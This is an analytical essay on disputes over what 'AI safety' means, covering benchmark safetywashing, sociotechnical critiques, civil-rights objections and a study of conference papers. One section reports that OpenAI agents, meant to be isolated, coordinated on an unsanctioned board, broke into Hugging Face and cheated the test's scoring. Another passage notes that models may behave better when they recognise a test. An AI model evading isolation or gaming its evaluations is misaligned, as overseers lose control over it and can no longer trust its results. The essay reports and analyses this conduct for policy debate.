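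Winner thought that treating a harm as a risk also delays action. Each side can demand better evidence of how large the risk is, and the harm continues while researchers gather that evidence. He cites a study of residents of Love Canal, a New York neighbourhood beside an abandoned chemical dump. A geneticist found signs that the chemicals might have damaged their chromosomes, but he urged caution in interpreting the results because he had no suitable comparison group. Scientists thus had to be scrupulous in studying chemicals that others may have dumped recklessly. For some campaigners, Winner wrote, risk assessment "is simply not the right game to enter". He advised them to call pollution pollution, and to treat dangerous factory work as a question of social justice.

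His argument applies even more directly to "safer", because the word compares one option with another. Suppose a city is debating whether its police should use facial recognition at all. A supplier offers a new version that makes fewer false matches, and the council spends the next six months debating which version to use instead of whether to use any of them. The new version may be safer, but residents who didn't want the police to identify everyone at a demonstration have still lost, and a more accurate system may be worse for them.

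Still, refusing to compare has its own drawbacks. If the health service in the earlier example called System A a hazard and removed it, doctors would have to set a million doses by hand and might injure more patients. Winner's advice works best when the harm is already plain, or when those who suffer it get little of the benefit. He also accepted that "risk" was the right word for some technologies with deeply uncertain effects, such as early genetic engineering. Loss of control over AI seems to fit that exception well.

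### What safety scores measure

Most claims about the safety of AI models are based on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks, rather than on counts of injuries. A benchmark may measure something other than safety.

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) examined this problem in *Safetywashing*, their term for presenting a general gain in capability as progress in safety. They collected the results of dozens of language models on ordinary tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming. From these they calculated one capability score for each model, using the weighted average that best captures the differences between models. They then calculated the correlation between the models' ranking on each safety benchmark and their ranking on capability, where 1 means the rankings are identical and 0 means they are unrelated.

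Many of the correlations with capability were high, at about 0.8 for TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, and similar for ETHICS, a test of moral judgement. A developer could improve on both simply by training a larger model. Small differences in measurement also mattered. Of two common ways to check whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy, one correlated almost perfectly with capability and the other only weakly. Tests of bias and of resistance to deliberate attacks were generally less correlated with capability. On a test of knowledge useful for making weapons, more capable models looked less safe because they knew more.

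An improvement that correlates highly with general capability can still be valuable. If a more knowledgeable model tells people fewer falsehoods about medicine, patients benefit whatever the reason. Ren and colleagues were asking instead whether safety research achieved anything that larger models wouldn't have brought anyway. They recommend reserving the name "safety research" for goals that can be separated from general capability. That is a reasonable way to decide which research deserves a safety budget, but it would be an odd definition of safety, because it wouldn't count a drug program as safer if it injured fewer patients because it had become better at arithmetic.

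Other benchmarks depend on people's opinions of what is harmful. Developers commonly ask a few raters to judge each answer and keep only the majority's verdict. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) built the DICES dataset to study the disagreement this procedure discards. In one part, 123 American raters from different ethnic, gender and age groups each judged the same 350 conversations, in which people had often tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something harmful. In the other part, 173 raters in the United States and India judged 990 conversations. With so many ratings of each conversation, researchers can see whether disagreement is scattered among raters or follows demographic lines.

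*Annotation Alignment* (Movva, Koh and Pierson, 2024) used the 350 conversations to test whether the language model GPT-4 could stand in for human raters. The study kept 112 raters from ten groups defined by race and gender. GPT-4's ratings correlated more closely with the average human rating (0.59) than the typical rater's did (0.51). But GPT-4 couldn't predict when one group would find a conversation more unsafe than another group did. A company that replaced its raters with GPT-4 would get a good approximation of the average rating but would no longer know who disagreed with it.

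The same study gives reasons not to read too much into group averages. People of the same race and gender differed a great deal, and the dataset was too small to show whether GPT-4 agreed better with some groups than with others. Some disagreement between raters is also due only to carelessness or a confusing question.

*Whose View of Safety?* (Rastogi et al., 2025) found similar patterns when it asked a large and varied pool of raters about images that AI systems had generated from 1,000 prompts. Groups differed in how harmful they found the images, and the differences depended on the kind of content. This is a problem for any company that publishes a single safety score for an image generator, because the score would change with the mix of raters even if the images stayed the same.

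Language can have a similar effect, because a model that passes every test in English may behave differently for someone who writes in Bengali. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025), the report of a meeting of more than 45 specialists, found that multilingual safety benchmarks were scarce and that the communities most affected by AI had too few ways to take part.

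Part of the problem has nothing to do with values, and better statistics would fix it. *Measuring What Matters* (Bean et al., 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models and found that only 16% of the papers used statistical tests to compare models. Without such a test, a reader can't tell whether a model that scores two points higher is safer or the difference is due to chance.

### Stating the values

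The usual reply is that every safety standard rests on values, so the objection is not specific to AI. ISO and IEC, for example, define tolerable risk by the current values of society. Aviation regulators' limit on catastrophic failures is useful to engineers even though the regulators had to choose it. On this view, people who make safety claims should state their assumptions.

Risk specialists have been asking analysts for decades to state their value judgements. *The Concept of Risk* (1980), a dissertation on nuclear safety, argued that risk assessment shouldn't be a primary guide to decisions unless analysts state and justify the values in it, because its factual tone otherwise keeps people from debating them. Nearly forty years later, *The Ethical Foundations of Risk Analysis* (Rozell, 2018) found that specialists still rarely discussed those values explicitly. *Philosophical Perspectives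 on Risk* traces all the main forms of technological risk analysis to a single model, which multiplies objective probabilities by an objective measure of harm. Anyone who uses that model has already chosen to add up harm without considering who bears it.

Starr and Whipple thought formal analysis could help because it forces people to write down their assumptions. An honest claim about System B might read: "In one year, System B caused 20% fewer serious bleeding injuries than System A among a million patients, according to hospital records. Among patients with weak kidneys, the rate rose from 1 to 12 per 10,000. We did not count minor bleeding." A doctor who read this would know not to use System B for patients with weak kidneys.

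Openness about values doesn't resolve every dispute, though. Starr and Whipple cite a study of attitudes to nuclear power in which most of the disagreement came from different beliefs about how likely an accident was. People who disagree about the probability of an AI takeover are in much the same position, and they could publish all their values without coming any closer to agreement. Openness also doesn't answer Winner's objection, since a company can be completely open about how it compared two versions of a product that some people don't want at all.

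Letting the public decide, as Starr wanted, doesn't fully solve the problem either. If the million patients each voted for the program that was safer for them, 95% would choose System B and outvote the patients with weak kidneys. A limit on the risk to any one group would protect those patients, but only if somebody had set it before the vote and the majority couldn't remove it.

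## The objection that safety is not a property of the model alone

Suppose the dosing program from the previous section calculates each dose from the patient's weight in kilograms, and a nurse types the weight in pounds. The patient gets more than twice the right dose, although the program worked correctly. A hospital could prevent this with a clearer form, a pharmacist who checks unusual doses, or a pump that won't deliver them. These safeguards are outside the program, so a company that tests only the program can't tell whether a hospital has them.

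System safety engineers have argued for decades that nobody can say whether software is safe without specifying where and how people will use it, and many AI ethics researchers now argue the same about AI. In their view, harm comes from a model together with its users, the organisation that runs it and the setting.

In *AI safety on whose terms?*, published in the journal *Science*, Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson (2023) brought the argument to a wide scientific readership. They noted that big AI companies were reportedly investing heavily in safety research while cutting the "trust and safety" teams that dealt with harms from existing products. They called the field's technical agenda inadequate and wrote that only a sociotechnical approach could "truly limit current and potential dangers of advanced AI". Valenzuela and Harding (2024), in *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety*, report that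 at a Stanford workshop in November 2023, Lazar wanted researchers to combine technical work with an equally solid understanding of incentives and power.

### Two crashes and a cancer adviser

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), which used an office-cleaning robot as its example, sorted safety problems by where the technical design had gone wrong. Raji and Dobbe's *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024, first circulated in 2020) compared three of the earlier paper's five categories with real failures. The systems involved are now old, but the accident reports are unusually detailed.

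On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was crossing a road in Tempe, Arizona. Its software had failed to identify a pedestrian outside a crosswalk, and the test driver was looking at her phone. Uber expected its unfinished software to fail sometimes, so it put a driver in the car. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigated and found that managers could check after a drive whether the driver had been paying attention, but rarely did.

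The board gave the driver's conduct as the probable cause of the crash, and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of drivers as contributing factors. Raji and Dobbe overstate this finding when they write that the board declared Uber's "inadequate safety culture" the official cause, though Dobbe's later account is more accurate.

Two years earlier, a Tesla on Autopilot had driven into a lorry near Williston, Florida, killing the Tesla's driver. The system didn't distinguish the lorry's white side from the bright sky, so it neither braked nor gave a warning. The override worked, and the driver could have taken over at any moment. But the NTSB found that Tesla's design had let him stop watching the road for long periods, and he did nothing to avoid the crash.

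In Raji and Dobbe's medical example, the M. D. Anderson Cancer Center in Houston spent $62 million over five years on an advisory system based on IBM's Watson. Privacy law kept the system from using patient records, so it relied on guidelines and journal articles, and its advice was often too general to help. No doctor trusted it enough to use it on a real patient, so no one was harmed.

These cases show that a safeguard can work as designed and still fail because of how people use it. They don't support Raji and Dobbe's broader conclusion that investigators hardly ever blame a technical malfunction. The software missed the obstacle in both crashes, and better software would probably have saved both people.

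### Leveson's lessons

Dobbe went on to connect AI with the work of Nancy Leveson, a pioneer of system safety. She defines a hazard as a state of the system that will lead to an accident if it coincides with worst-case conditions outside the system. In Uber's case, the hazard was a car moving while nobody watched the road. Uber had some control over that state, but couldn't control when somebody would cross.

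*System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) applies seven of Leveson's lessons to AI. The first is that high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety. Weather forecasts are often wrong, but pilots can still fly safely because they get updated measurements and train for sudden changes. Conversely, a facial recognition system that never makes a mistake can be very dangerous when used by a government that persecutes a minority.

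Improving a component can even make the system worse. Suppose a program looks for tumours in scans and a doctor checks the scans it has cleared. Out of 1,000 tumours, the program misses 100, the doctor catches 80 of those, and 20 patients go home undiagnosed. A better program misses only 40. The doctor sees so few mistakes that she stops checking carefully and catches only 12, so 28 go home undiagnosed. These figures are invented, but the NTSB found the same kind of over-reliance in the Tesla crash.

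Dobbe's example of predictive policing shows how an accurate model can preserve an injustice. In a hypothetical city, two districts have equal crime, but police have always sent 60% of their patrols to the first. Officers record crime where they patrol, so the first district has 60% of the recorded crime. A model trained on those records predicts the same split, the police divide their patrols accordingly, and the prediction comes true. Nobody could find the fault by comparing the model's predictions with the records.

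According to Leveson, a controller, whether a person or a program, can keep a process safe only if it has a goal that includes the safety limits, the power to act, a way to observe what is happening, and a correct picture of the process. Dobbe uses these conditions to analyse the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud, partly on the basis of automated risk scores. The authorities had plenty of power to act, but their picture of the process left out the harm a false accusation does to a family, and some families lost their homes. If the authorities had included this harm, they might have set a limit such as "never demand repayment before an appeal".

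*AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025) applied the argument to the International AI Safety Report, a survey by 96 experts whose glossary defined a system's safety mainly as avoiding harmful outputs. Dobbe replied that this definition describes reliability, and that "Safe General-Purpose AI" is an oxymoron. If engineers can only state safety requirements for a particular use, they can't state them for a general-purpose model.

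This objection correctly rules out certifying a model as safe for every use, but it is a weaker argument against testing the model itself. Steel is general-purpose too. No regulator certifies it as safe for every purpose, and engineers assess each bridge separately. Steelmakers still measure its strength, because engineers need to know it to design a bridge.

### What the model cannot see

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reached a similar conclusion by considering misuse in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024). Their example is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email that tricks somebody into opening a harmful link. The email may be ordinary, such as a reminder about a deadline. The harm is in the web page behind the link, which the model has no access to. A developer could only be sure of preventing such emails by making the model refuse to write any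 emails. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather rely on email scanners and lists of malicious addresses, which work no matter who wrote the message.

They also suggest that the assumption that safety is a property of models is popular because, if it were true, a company could test a model, declare it safe and release it, and courts would know whom to hold liable if the guarantee failed.

Their essay's argument is more qualified than its title suggests. It mainly concerns misuse, and they think it applies less strongly to accidents and bias. They also accept that developers should train models to refuse some requests whatever the context, such as requests for sexual images of children. They listed nonconsensual intimate images as another exception until a reader pointed out that a model can't tell whether the person pictured consented. Many developers block all nude images anyway, because this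 inconveniences users far less than blocking all emails would. So whether to put a safeguard inside the model depends partly on how many harmless requests it would also block.

The essay dates from March 2024, when people mostly used models as chatbots that answered one request at a time. An agent that chooses the victims, writes the emails and builds the fake web page has most of the context that the chatbot lacked, and its developer can train it to refuse. A careful criminal can still hide that context by dividing the work among several accounts. The essay's reassurance about biological weapons, that models mostly repeated what was already online, was a judgement about the models of its time.

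Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replied that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or its setting, and that deciding where each belongs takes skill. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept nearly all of this, since they had already said that aligning models wasn't useless.

### Doing what the designers wanted

Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer, objects to the goal of alignment, or at least to calling it safety. In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2023), she separates two kinds of requirement that AI researchers tend to merge. A system requirement specifies what the designers want the system to do. A safety requirement limits the harm the system may cause to others, including harm it causes by doing exactly what the designers wanted.

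Her example is a driverless car that has to turn. The system requirement is that the car moves into the correct lane in time. The safety requirement is that it does not cross a lane boundary if this would force anyone driving at a legal speed to brake, accelerate or swerve at more than 2 metres per second squared. For someone braking, that means losing about 7 km/h every second. A car that cuts off a motorcyclist to reach the correct lane in time meets the system requirement but violates the safety requirement.

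Khlaaf classes alignment as a system requirement because it concerns whether the system does what people intend. An alignment researcher could answer that a car with properly human values would also care about the motorcyclist. Khlaaf responds that a risk assessment would still be necessary, because a well-meant specification can have effects nobody foresaw. She's right, but safety engineers need alignment too. A limit on lane changes works only if the car obeys it, and much of alignment research is about getting very capable systems to obey their limits.

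Khlaaf also wants developers to state the conditions they designed a system for. A car that drives safely on a motorway in clear weather may be dangerous in a snowy city. Aviation regulators likewise approve a particular aircraft design against particular requirements.

### "Safety revisionism"

Khlaaf later extended her complaint to the rest of the field's vocabulary. With Sarah Myers West, she accuses AI companies and safety organisations of "safety revisionism", or replacing established safety methods with vaguer ones under the same names. They are most worried about military systems, where officials may take a familiar term as evidence that a developer has met a familiar standard.

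Their main example is the "safety case", which in engineering is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a specific use in a defined environment. The kind of public decision that Starr wanted first sets the acceptable level of risk, and the safety case then shows whether the system meets it. Engineers often express the target as a number. At the strictest of four common levels, a protective system may fail at most once in every 10,000 times it is needed, and at the loosest, once in ten.

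Khlaaf and West found that Google DeepMind's safety framework used a safety case to help set the safety target, instead of setting the target first. Other proposals would have developers argue that a model will not "cause large-scale catastrophe", without giving a probability or defining a catastrophe.

The meaning of "red-teaming" has changed in a similar way. In cybersecurity, a red team stages a realistic attack to test whether an organisation can detect it and respond. In AI, the term usually means prompting a model until it produces something harmful and then adjusting the model. That can be useful, but it doesn't test whether anyone at the company would notice a real attack.

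The link between borrowed safety terms and military adoption is harder to establish. Khlaaf and West criticise a US Defense Department task force for assessing models by their general capabilities and then handing over to a unit for "rapid user-centric experimentation". The Navy's chief information officer had warned that commercial models were "not recommended for operational use cases". Khlaaf and West also describe how Israeli forces in Gaza used AI to transcribe and translate intercepted messages, despite evidence that such models handled Arabic poorly. These examples are good evidence that armed forces adopt AI without enough testing, but they don't show that the borrowed terms caused it. A military in a hurry might have done the same even if no AI company had ever written a "safety case".

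Khlaaf acknowledged in 2023 that many of the methods that give engineers confidence in ordinary software don't yet work for machine learning, and that nobody can reliably quantify many of its failures. A company might therefore be unable to write a traditional safety case for a large model. Khlaaf and West see this as a reason to keep such models out of weapons and critical infrastructure. A developer who goes ahead with a weaker method could at least avoid calling the result a safety case.

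### The break-in at Hugging Face

The dispute became much more concrete in July 2026, when OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent a total of six days at OpenAI investigating what the agents had done for *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Two of the three worked for METR, an independent evaluator. They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated, had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how OpenAI scored the test. According to Greenblatt's summary (2026), agents had found a way to cheat within four hours and then cooperated for days to get the scoring system to accept it.

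Many people took this as evidence of a fault in the models. Nobody had told the agents to attack another company, and a better-behaved model might have reported the gap in its isolation and stopped. The think tank CNAS (2026) saw a growing imbalance between what AI can do and people's ability to control it. METR has since called for inquiries into the root causes of such behaviour. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants to know whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the developer's planned fix would remove the cause.

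Others saw a failure of governance. *Who Is AI Risk For?* (Domino and Weedon, 2026) objects to treating risk as an objective property of models, because people choose which risks to name and measure. It points out that METR's investigation excluded governance, even though METR's report described several human design decisions that contributed to the break-in. The paper argues that talk of escaped AI leaves responsibility with the laboratories and their technical experts and pushes aside questions of accountability and rights. *Detecting AI Agent Failures Is Not Enough to Govern Them* (Singh, 2026) makes a similar point about the phrase "going rogue". OpenAI had trained its agents to persist and had left them considerable freedom to choose their methods, which Singh calls "delegated discretion".

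The best evidence for this reading is a timeline in *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026), assembled from OpenAI's own disclosures. On 26 May, an internal team noticed an agent using the internet without permission. After a security alert on 27 June, staff advised that the test didn't have to stop. Another alert on 5 July revealed a serious breach of an internal system, and OpenAI made partial repairs and resumed the test on 7 July. The attack on Hugging Face began three days later. On 29 July, 64 days after the first warning, OpenAI found the last of the models still running.

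Given those dates, the models don't seem to have been the whole problem. If OpenAI had kept the test switched off after 5 July, the attack would almost certainly not have happened. But Nguyen and colleagues go too far when they describe model outputs as "simply the result of processes and decisions made by humans". People did make all the decisions, including those about training, but an investigator still has to find out which decisions to change. If training had rewarded the agents for cheating, a stronger barrier around the next test would not remove that cause.

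Blaming the models doesn't excuse OpenAI. It trained them, so it is responsible for their faults, just as a carmaker is responsible for faulty brakes.

The governance reading is also in some tension with Leveson, whose last lesson is that "blame is the enemy of safety". People who fear punishment hide their mistakes, so nobody learns from them. Nguyen and colleagues, however, are writing for prosecutors and regulators, who have to assign responsibility. American aviation deals with this conflict partly by separating the search for causes from the assignment of responsibility. The NTSB looks for causes, and the law bars its conclusions from lawsuits for damages.

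### Different models on the same tests

Safety depends at least partly on the model, because different models behave differently in the same setting. In their study of safetywashing, Ren and colleagues compared dozens of language models on the same safety benchmarks and found different scores. Many of those benchmarks largely measured general capability, but capability is also a property of the model.

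Benchmark scores can't show how much the setting matters, because every model takes the same test. A model may also behave better when it recognises that it is being tested.

An example with invented figures shows how the two factors interact. Suppose a company runs 10,000 tasks, and every attempt to cheat that gets past its controls causes an incident.

| | Controls miss 1% of attempts | Controls miss 50% of attempts |
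|---|---|---|
| Model cheats in 1% of runs | 1 incident | 50 incidents |
| Model cheats in 60% of runs | 60 incidents | 3,000 incidents |

The worse model with good controls causes more incidents than the better model with poor controls. If the worse model cheated in 45% of runs instead, it would cause fewer, so neither a model's score nor an inspection of the company would be enough on its own to predict which one causes more incidents.

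The table also assumes that each attempt succeeds or fails independently. At OpenAI, the agents shared what they found, so one agent's discovery could help hundreds of others. A test of a single agent would miss this effect, which is a good example of what Leveson means by a property of the system. It arose mostly among copies of AI models, without human carelessness or bias.

Both sides have already conceded a good deal. Data & Society, a research institute that strongly favours the wider view, calls technical measures such as finding vulnerabilities "necessary for safe AI" in its *Sociotechnical Approach to AI Policy*. On the other side, the AI safety researcher Andrew Critch warned colleagues in *Safety isn't safety without a social model* (2024) that no technical field is certain to help humanity regardless of how people apply it.

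Researchers have also proposed tests that cover both the model and its use. Data & Society's *Why AI Safety Requires a Sociotechnical Approach* (2024) recommends a framework by Laura Weidinger and colleagues that evaluates what a model can do, how people interact with it and how it affects the wider system. Defenders and critics of model testing can agree that a good score doesn't make a hospital or a laboratory safe, but that a hospital should still want to know the score.

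They should also be able to agree on how to investigate the next break-in. METR wants independent researchers to have deep access and says a full inquiry could take weeks or months. Those researchers would need the training records to find out why agents cheated. They would also need the company's internal messages and interviews with its managers to find out why it restarted a test two days after a serious alert.

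## The objection that some people's harms are not counted

Civil rights advocates object that the words people use for AI harms leave harms to some groups out of "safety", however severe they are. Officials and researchers usually call it bias when an AI system treats Black tenants or disabled claimants unfairly, but they call it a catastrophe when a system might harm everyone, and governments hold summits about it. The harms also differ in how visible they are. Nobody disputes that something went wrong at Hugging Face, and three investigators spent six days finding out what, whereas a tenant wrongly rejected by a screening program may never learn that a program was involved.

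### Bias and catastrophe

The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, a coalition of more than 240 American organisations, and its allies made this objection in their *Civil Rights Letter to House Democratic AI Commission* (July 2026). The letter gives examples from housing, hiring, public benefits and policing. Programs have advised landlords to reject qualified Black and Latino renters and have wrongly ended disabled people's benefits. A hiring program may learn to rate applicants as qualified only if they resemble past recruits, so a company that used to hire mostly white people will go on doing so. A program that values houses may learn from prices that still reflect redlining, the old practice of refusing mortgages in Black neighbourhoods.

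The signatories described all this in the language of product safety. They wrote that anyone who fails to make an AI system safe should answer for the damage, and that such a powerful service deserves "a higher standard of safety, not a lower one". In *How the Great American AI Act Harms Workers, Children, and Civil Rights* (2026), Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that also campaigns on catastrophic risk, counts fixing a biased model as core safety work.

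The complaint dates back at least to the 2023 Bletchley summit, when a contributor to the academic blog Crooked Timber pointed out that AI errors had already deprived people of state benefits and asylum, while the summit's idea of safety concerned a danger hundreds of years away. That estimate of the timing now looks wrong, since Christiano talks about the next three years, but the people who lost their benefits still have the same complaint.

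### Wynter's argument

The most ambitious form of this objection comes from *Whose Safety?* (2026), by Mírian Silva, a fellow of the group Black in AI Safety & Ethics, and Serena Oduro of Data & Society. They start from the work of Sylvia Wynter, a Jamaican writer and philosopher. Wynter argued that Western thinkers described one kind of person, the prosperous white man, as the human being in general. Everybody else then looked like a lesser version, and Europeans used that ranking to justify slavery and colonial rule.

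Silva and Oduro apply this to people who say they want to protect humanity. If those people picture humanity as Wynter describes, they will see a danger to the man in that picture as a danger to everyone, but will see a danger mainly to Black people as one group's problem and give it a milder name. Silva and Oduro therefore think the line between catastrophe and bias depends on who is harmed, not on how severe the harm is. They also trace the safety community's ideas back to eugenics.

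Silva and Oduro draw part of their evidence from AI companies' safety frameworks, which generally require action when a model could help with weapons or cyber attacks, or might escape control. Most don't require action when a model systematically disadvantages Black people in housing or employment. The two exceptions they mention are NVIDIA, which sends "unlawful discrimination at scale" to an ethics committee for mandatory review, and Cohere, whose framework covers discriminatory outcomes from ordinary use.

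This evidence doesn't fully support their conclusion. A framework limited to weapons, hacking and loss of control also leaves out identity theft and bad financial advice, which plenty of prosperous white men suffer. The size of the harm explains those omissions better than race does. Wynter's argument is more persuasive about where people set the cut-off for how large a harm must be to count. People who are unlikely to suffer slow, scattered harms can easily choose a cut-off that excludes those harms, and Black Americans have had more than their share of them.

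### A count of 69,290 papers

Silva and Oduro also tested their argument on published research. They collected the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers that ten leading conferences accepted between 2020 and 2025. Four of the conferences cover machine learning, three language technology and three AI ethics. A language model sorted the papers into safety, ethics, reliability and everything else. A related model then reread the 8,374 papers sorted into safety or ethics and removed those in which the subject was only a side issue. This left 2,182 safety papers and 4,226 ethics papers.

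The number of safety papers grew from 34 in 2020, or 0.5% of the total, to 1,282 in 2025, or 6.4%. Ethics papers stayed between 5% and 7% of the total and fell behind safety papers for the first time in 2025, with 1,213. The number of ethics papers still nearly quadrupled from 2020 to 2025 because the conferences grew.

The two fields' abstracts differ a great deal:

| | Safety papers | Ethics papers |
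|---|---|---|
| Mention harm to people or social groups | 11% | 78% |
| Mention race | 8 papers (0.4%) | 442 papers (10%) |
| Name Black or African-diaspora communities | none | 77 papers (1.8%) |
| Rely on automated measurements | 94% | 69% |
| Use data from human participants | 1.1% | 9.8% |

Six of the eight safety papers that mention race do so only because it is a label in a dataset. None of the safety papers name Black communities. If safety researchers named them as often as ethics researchers do, which is not very often, there would be about 40 such papers. Across both fields, 254 papers deal with race in any depth. More than half of these appeared at the three ethics conferences, which publish only 2.5% of all the papers. Only three of the 254 described the racial harm in terms of safety.

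Some of these results follow from how Silva and Oduro set up the count. They chose a narrow definition of safety in advance, because companies' frameworks use one, and they told the model to class most research on social bias in language models as ethics. They admit that this makes the finding that "race research is classified as ethics" partly true by construction. They therefore add three measures that they say don't depend on the sorting. Two of them, the choice of conference and the vocabulary for racial harm, seem independent. The third, the number of safety papers that mention race, does depend on the sorting, because the sorting determines which papers count as safety papers.

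The 11% figure shows how rarely safety abstracts mention social harms, but it may understate how often they mention people getting hurt. Under the coding rules, a mention of catastrophic risk alone didn't count as harm to people or groups, and neither did a general reference to "harmful content". An abstract about stopping AI from helping somebody start a plague could therefore score zero.

Silva and Oduro used only titles and abstracts, so they would have missed any discussion of race that appeared only in the body of a paper. They also left out journals, workshops and company reports. To check the coding, they had a second language model, from a different company, recode samples. The two models agreed well on which abstracts named Black communities or mentioned social harm, but less well on whether safety or ethics was central enough to keep a paper in the study. Their agreement on that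 question was 0.46, usually called moderate, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. One of the researchers reviewed the cases where the models disagreed, but nobody checked for mistakes that both models had made.

The papers' subject matter may also explain why some people are missing from them. Nearly three-quarters of the safety papers are about looking inside models, attacking them to find weaknesses, or training them to behave as intended. A paper on how a network stores facts, for example, is unlikely to mention people of any race. Only 28 of the 2,182 papers are mainly about control, deceptive models, dangerous capabilities or biological risk, so the conferences' safety research isn't much concerned with catastrophe either.

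Race comes up about 28 times as often in ethics abstracts as in safety abstracts. Among abstracts that mention harm to people or groups, the gap would be only roughly fourfold (13% of ethics papers and 3% of safety papers), assuming that every abstract that mentions race also mentions such harm. The sorting rule could account for much of the remaining gap. The study is good evidence that technical safety researchers seldom study the people whom AI affects, but much weaker evidence for Wynter's explanation of why.

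### Filters that harm minorities

Some safety measures harm minorities directly. One is detoxification, which changes a language model so that it produces less offensive text. Silva and Oduro cite a 2021 paper from NAACL, a language technology conference, which found that detoxification harmed speakers of African American English. They also list similar findings about hate-speech filters, and a 2025 paper on alignment training.

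The problem usually starts with the posts used to train a toxicity filter. People label thousands of them as offensive or harmless, and the filter learns from their labels. If the labellers don't know African American English, they will mark some friendly messages as offensive, and the filter will learn to treat the dialect itself as a sign of offensiveness. If a developer then trains a chatbot to avoid whatever the filter flags, the chatbot will also get worse at using the dialect. Its toxicity score will improve, so the developer can report that it has become safer, even though it now serves Black users less well.

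Segun, Adams and colleagues (2025) report in *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* that Meta's automated moderation in the Middle East and North Africa flagged posts wrongly 77% of the time in 2020. Presumably, 77% of the flagged posts were harmless, not 77% of all posts. Meta's moderation also missed hate speech in Ethiopia during the war in Tigray. A stricter filter would catch more hate speech but remove even more harmless posts. To reduce both mistakes, a company needs a filter that interprets local languages better.

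These cases are the strongest part of the objection. A safety team can reasonably say that it has no expertise in mortgage lending, but it can't disclaim responsibility for harm that its own filter caused and that nobody else is in a position to fix.

### A warning from the history of policing

Brian Chen, the policy director of Data & Society, has almost the opposite worry, that civil rights advocates will get their concerns into "AI safety" and regret it. *The Siren Song of "AI Safety"* (Chen, 2023) draws on *The First Civil Right*, a history of American criminal justice by the political scientist Naomi Murakawa.

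After the Second World War, white mobs were still attacking and killing Black Americans. President Harry Truman's administration responded by promoting a "right to safety and security", which it defined as freedom from "lawless violence". Murakawa argues that this definition made violence by the police and the courts look legitimate as long as officials followed the rules. Reformers focused on modernising the police instead of reducing violence, and in her account their work helped fill America's prisons. Many activists could then argue only about how fairly the state searched, arrested or executed people.

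Chen fears that AI policy will go the same way. Campaigners who object to the constant collection of personal data, or to software that employers use to control their workers, might get only technical audits and reporting requirements in the name of safety. A company could pass every audit and keep collecting the data. Chen wants AI to be safe, and he praises people who are making it less biased. But he objects to putting every concern about AI under one political banner, as Kamala Harris had done two weeks earlier when she called for action on "the full spectrum of AI risk".

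The warning fits police facial recognition well, since a good audit result would make the software easier to justify. But the comparison has limits, because police reform gave the police more resources, while an audit mostly gives a developer more work. The American imprisonment rate also stayed fairly steady until the early 1970s, about a generation after Truman's programme, so other causes must have contributed a lot to its rise. And some of the people most worried about AI safety now want to limit how fast companies develop AI, which would restrict them much more than a paperwork requirement.

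### What American civil rights organisations have asked for

Most civil rights organisations have been less wary of the word than Chen. In 2025 they mainly tried to protect state laws. That June, more than 50 organisations signed a Leadership Conference letter opposing a ten-year ban on enforcing state and local AI laws. The Senate rejected the ban 99 to 1. In July the Trump administration issued an order against "woke AI" in government purchasing. Alejandra Montoya-Boyer of the Leadership Conference (2025) replied that there was "no such thing as woke AI", only AI that discriminates and AI that works for people.

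In December, President Trump signed another order against state AI laws. Maya Wiley, who leads the coalition, objected to banning local protections when there were no federal ones. In a joint response that the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law published, she said automated systems had wrongly kept "countless individuals" from housing, health care and jobs.

These groups' fears are clearest in the dispute over the Great American AI Act, a bipartisan draft bill from June 2026. According to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026), the draft dealt with catastrophic risks and would also have barred states for three years from regulating the development of AI models. "Leaving civil rights behind is unacceptable," Montoya-Boyer said at a press conference covered by Route Fifty in *Worries mount about another state AI law preemption* (2026).

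The draft left states free to regulate how people use AI, so a state could still have punished a landlord for relying on a biased program. Americans for Responsible Innovation answered that this division doesn't work, because the developer controls the training data and is the one who can fix the model.

When a Senate committee took up several technology bills in August, eight civil rights organisations complained that the bills would protect children's privacy but do nothing about discrimination. "Guardrails absent civil rights protections are not meaningful guardrails," they wrote in *Civil Rights Advocates on Senate Commerce Committee Markup* (2026). They cited a poll in which 75% of respondents wanted companies that use AI for decisions about jobs, loans and housing to prove that it doesn't discriminate. The Leadership Conference commissioned the poll, an online survey of 1,000 adults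 with a margin of error of about three points (*New Poll Shows Overwhelming Support for Policies Preventing AI Discrimination and Bias*, 2026). The poll is good evidence that the requirement is popular, but it doesn't show whether people think of discrimination as a safety problem.

Statements made that September show how the two causes fit together. On the 14th, Common Cause and eight other organizations (2026) wrote to Senate leaders about a cryptocurrency bill that would let financial firms test AI with exemptions from existing rules. They cited National Fair Housing Alliance research that found leading language models steered Black homebuyers towards areas with less economic opportunity. The next day, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU, 2026) objected to the same provision. It thought this was a strange time for Congress to weaken people's rights for the sake of AI experiments,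 since AI leaders were warning of catastrophe and asking for regulation.

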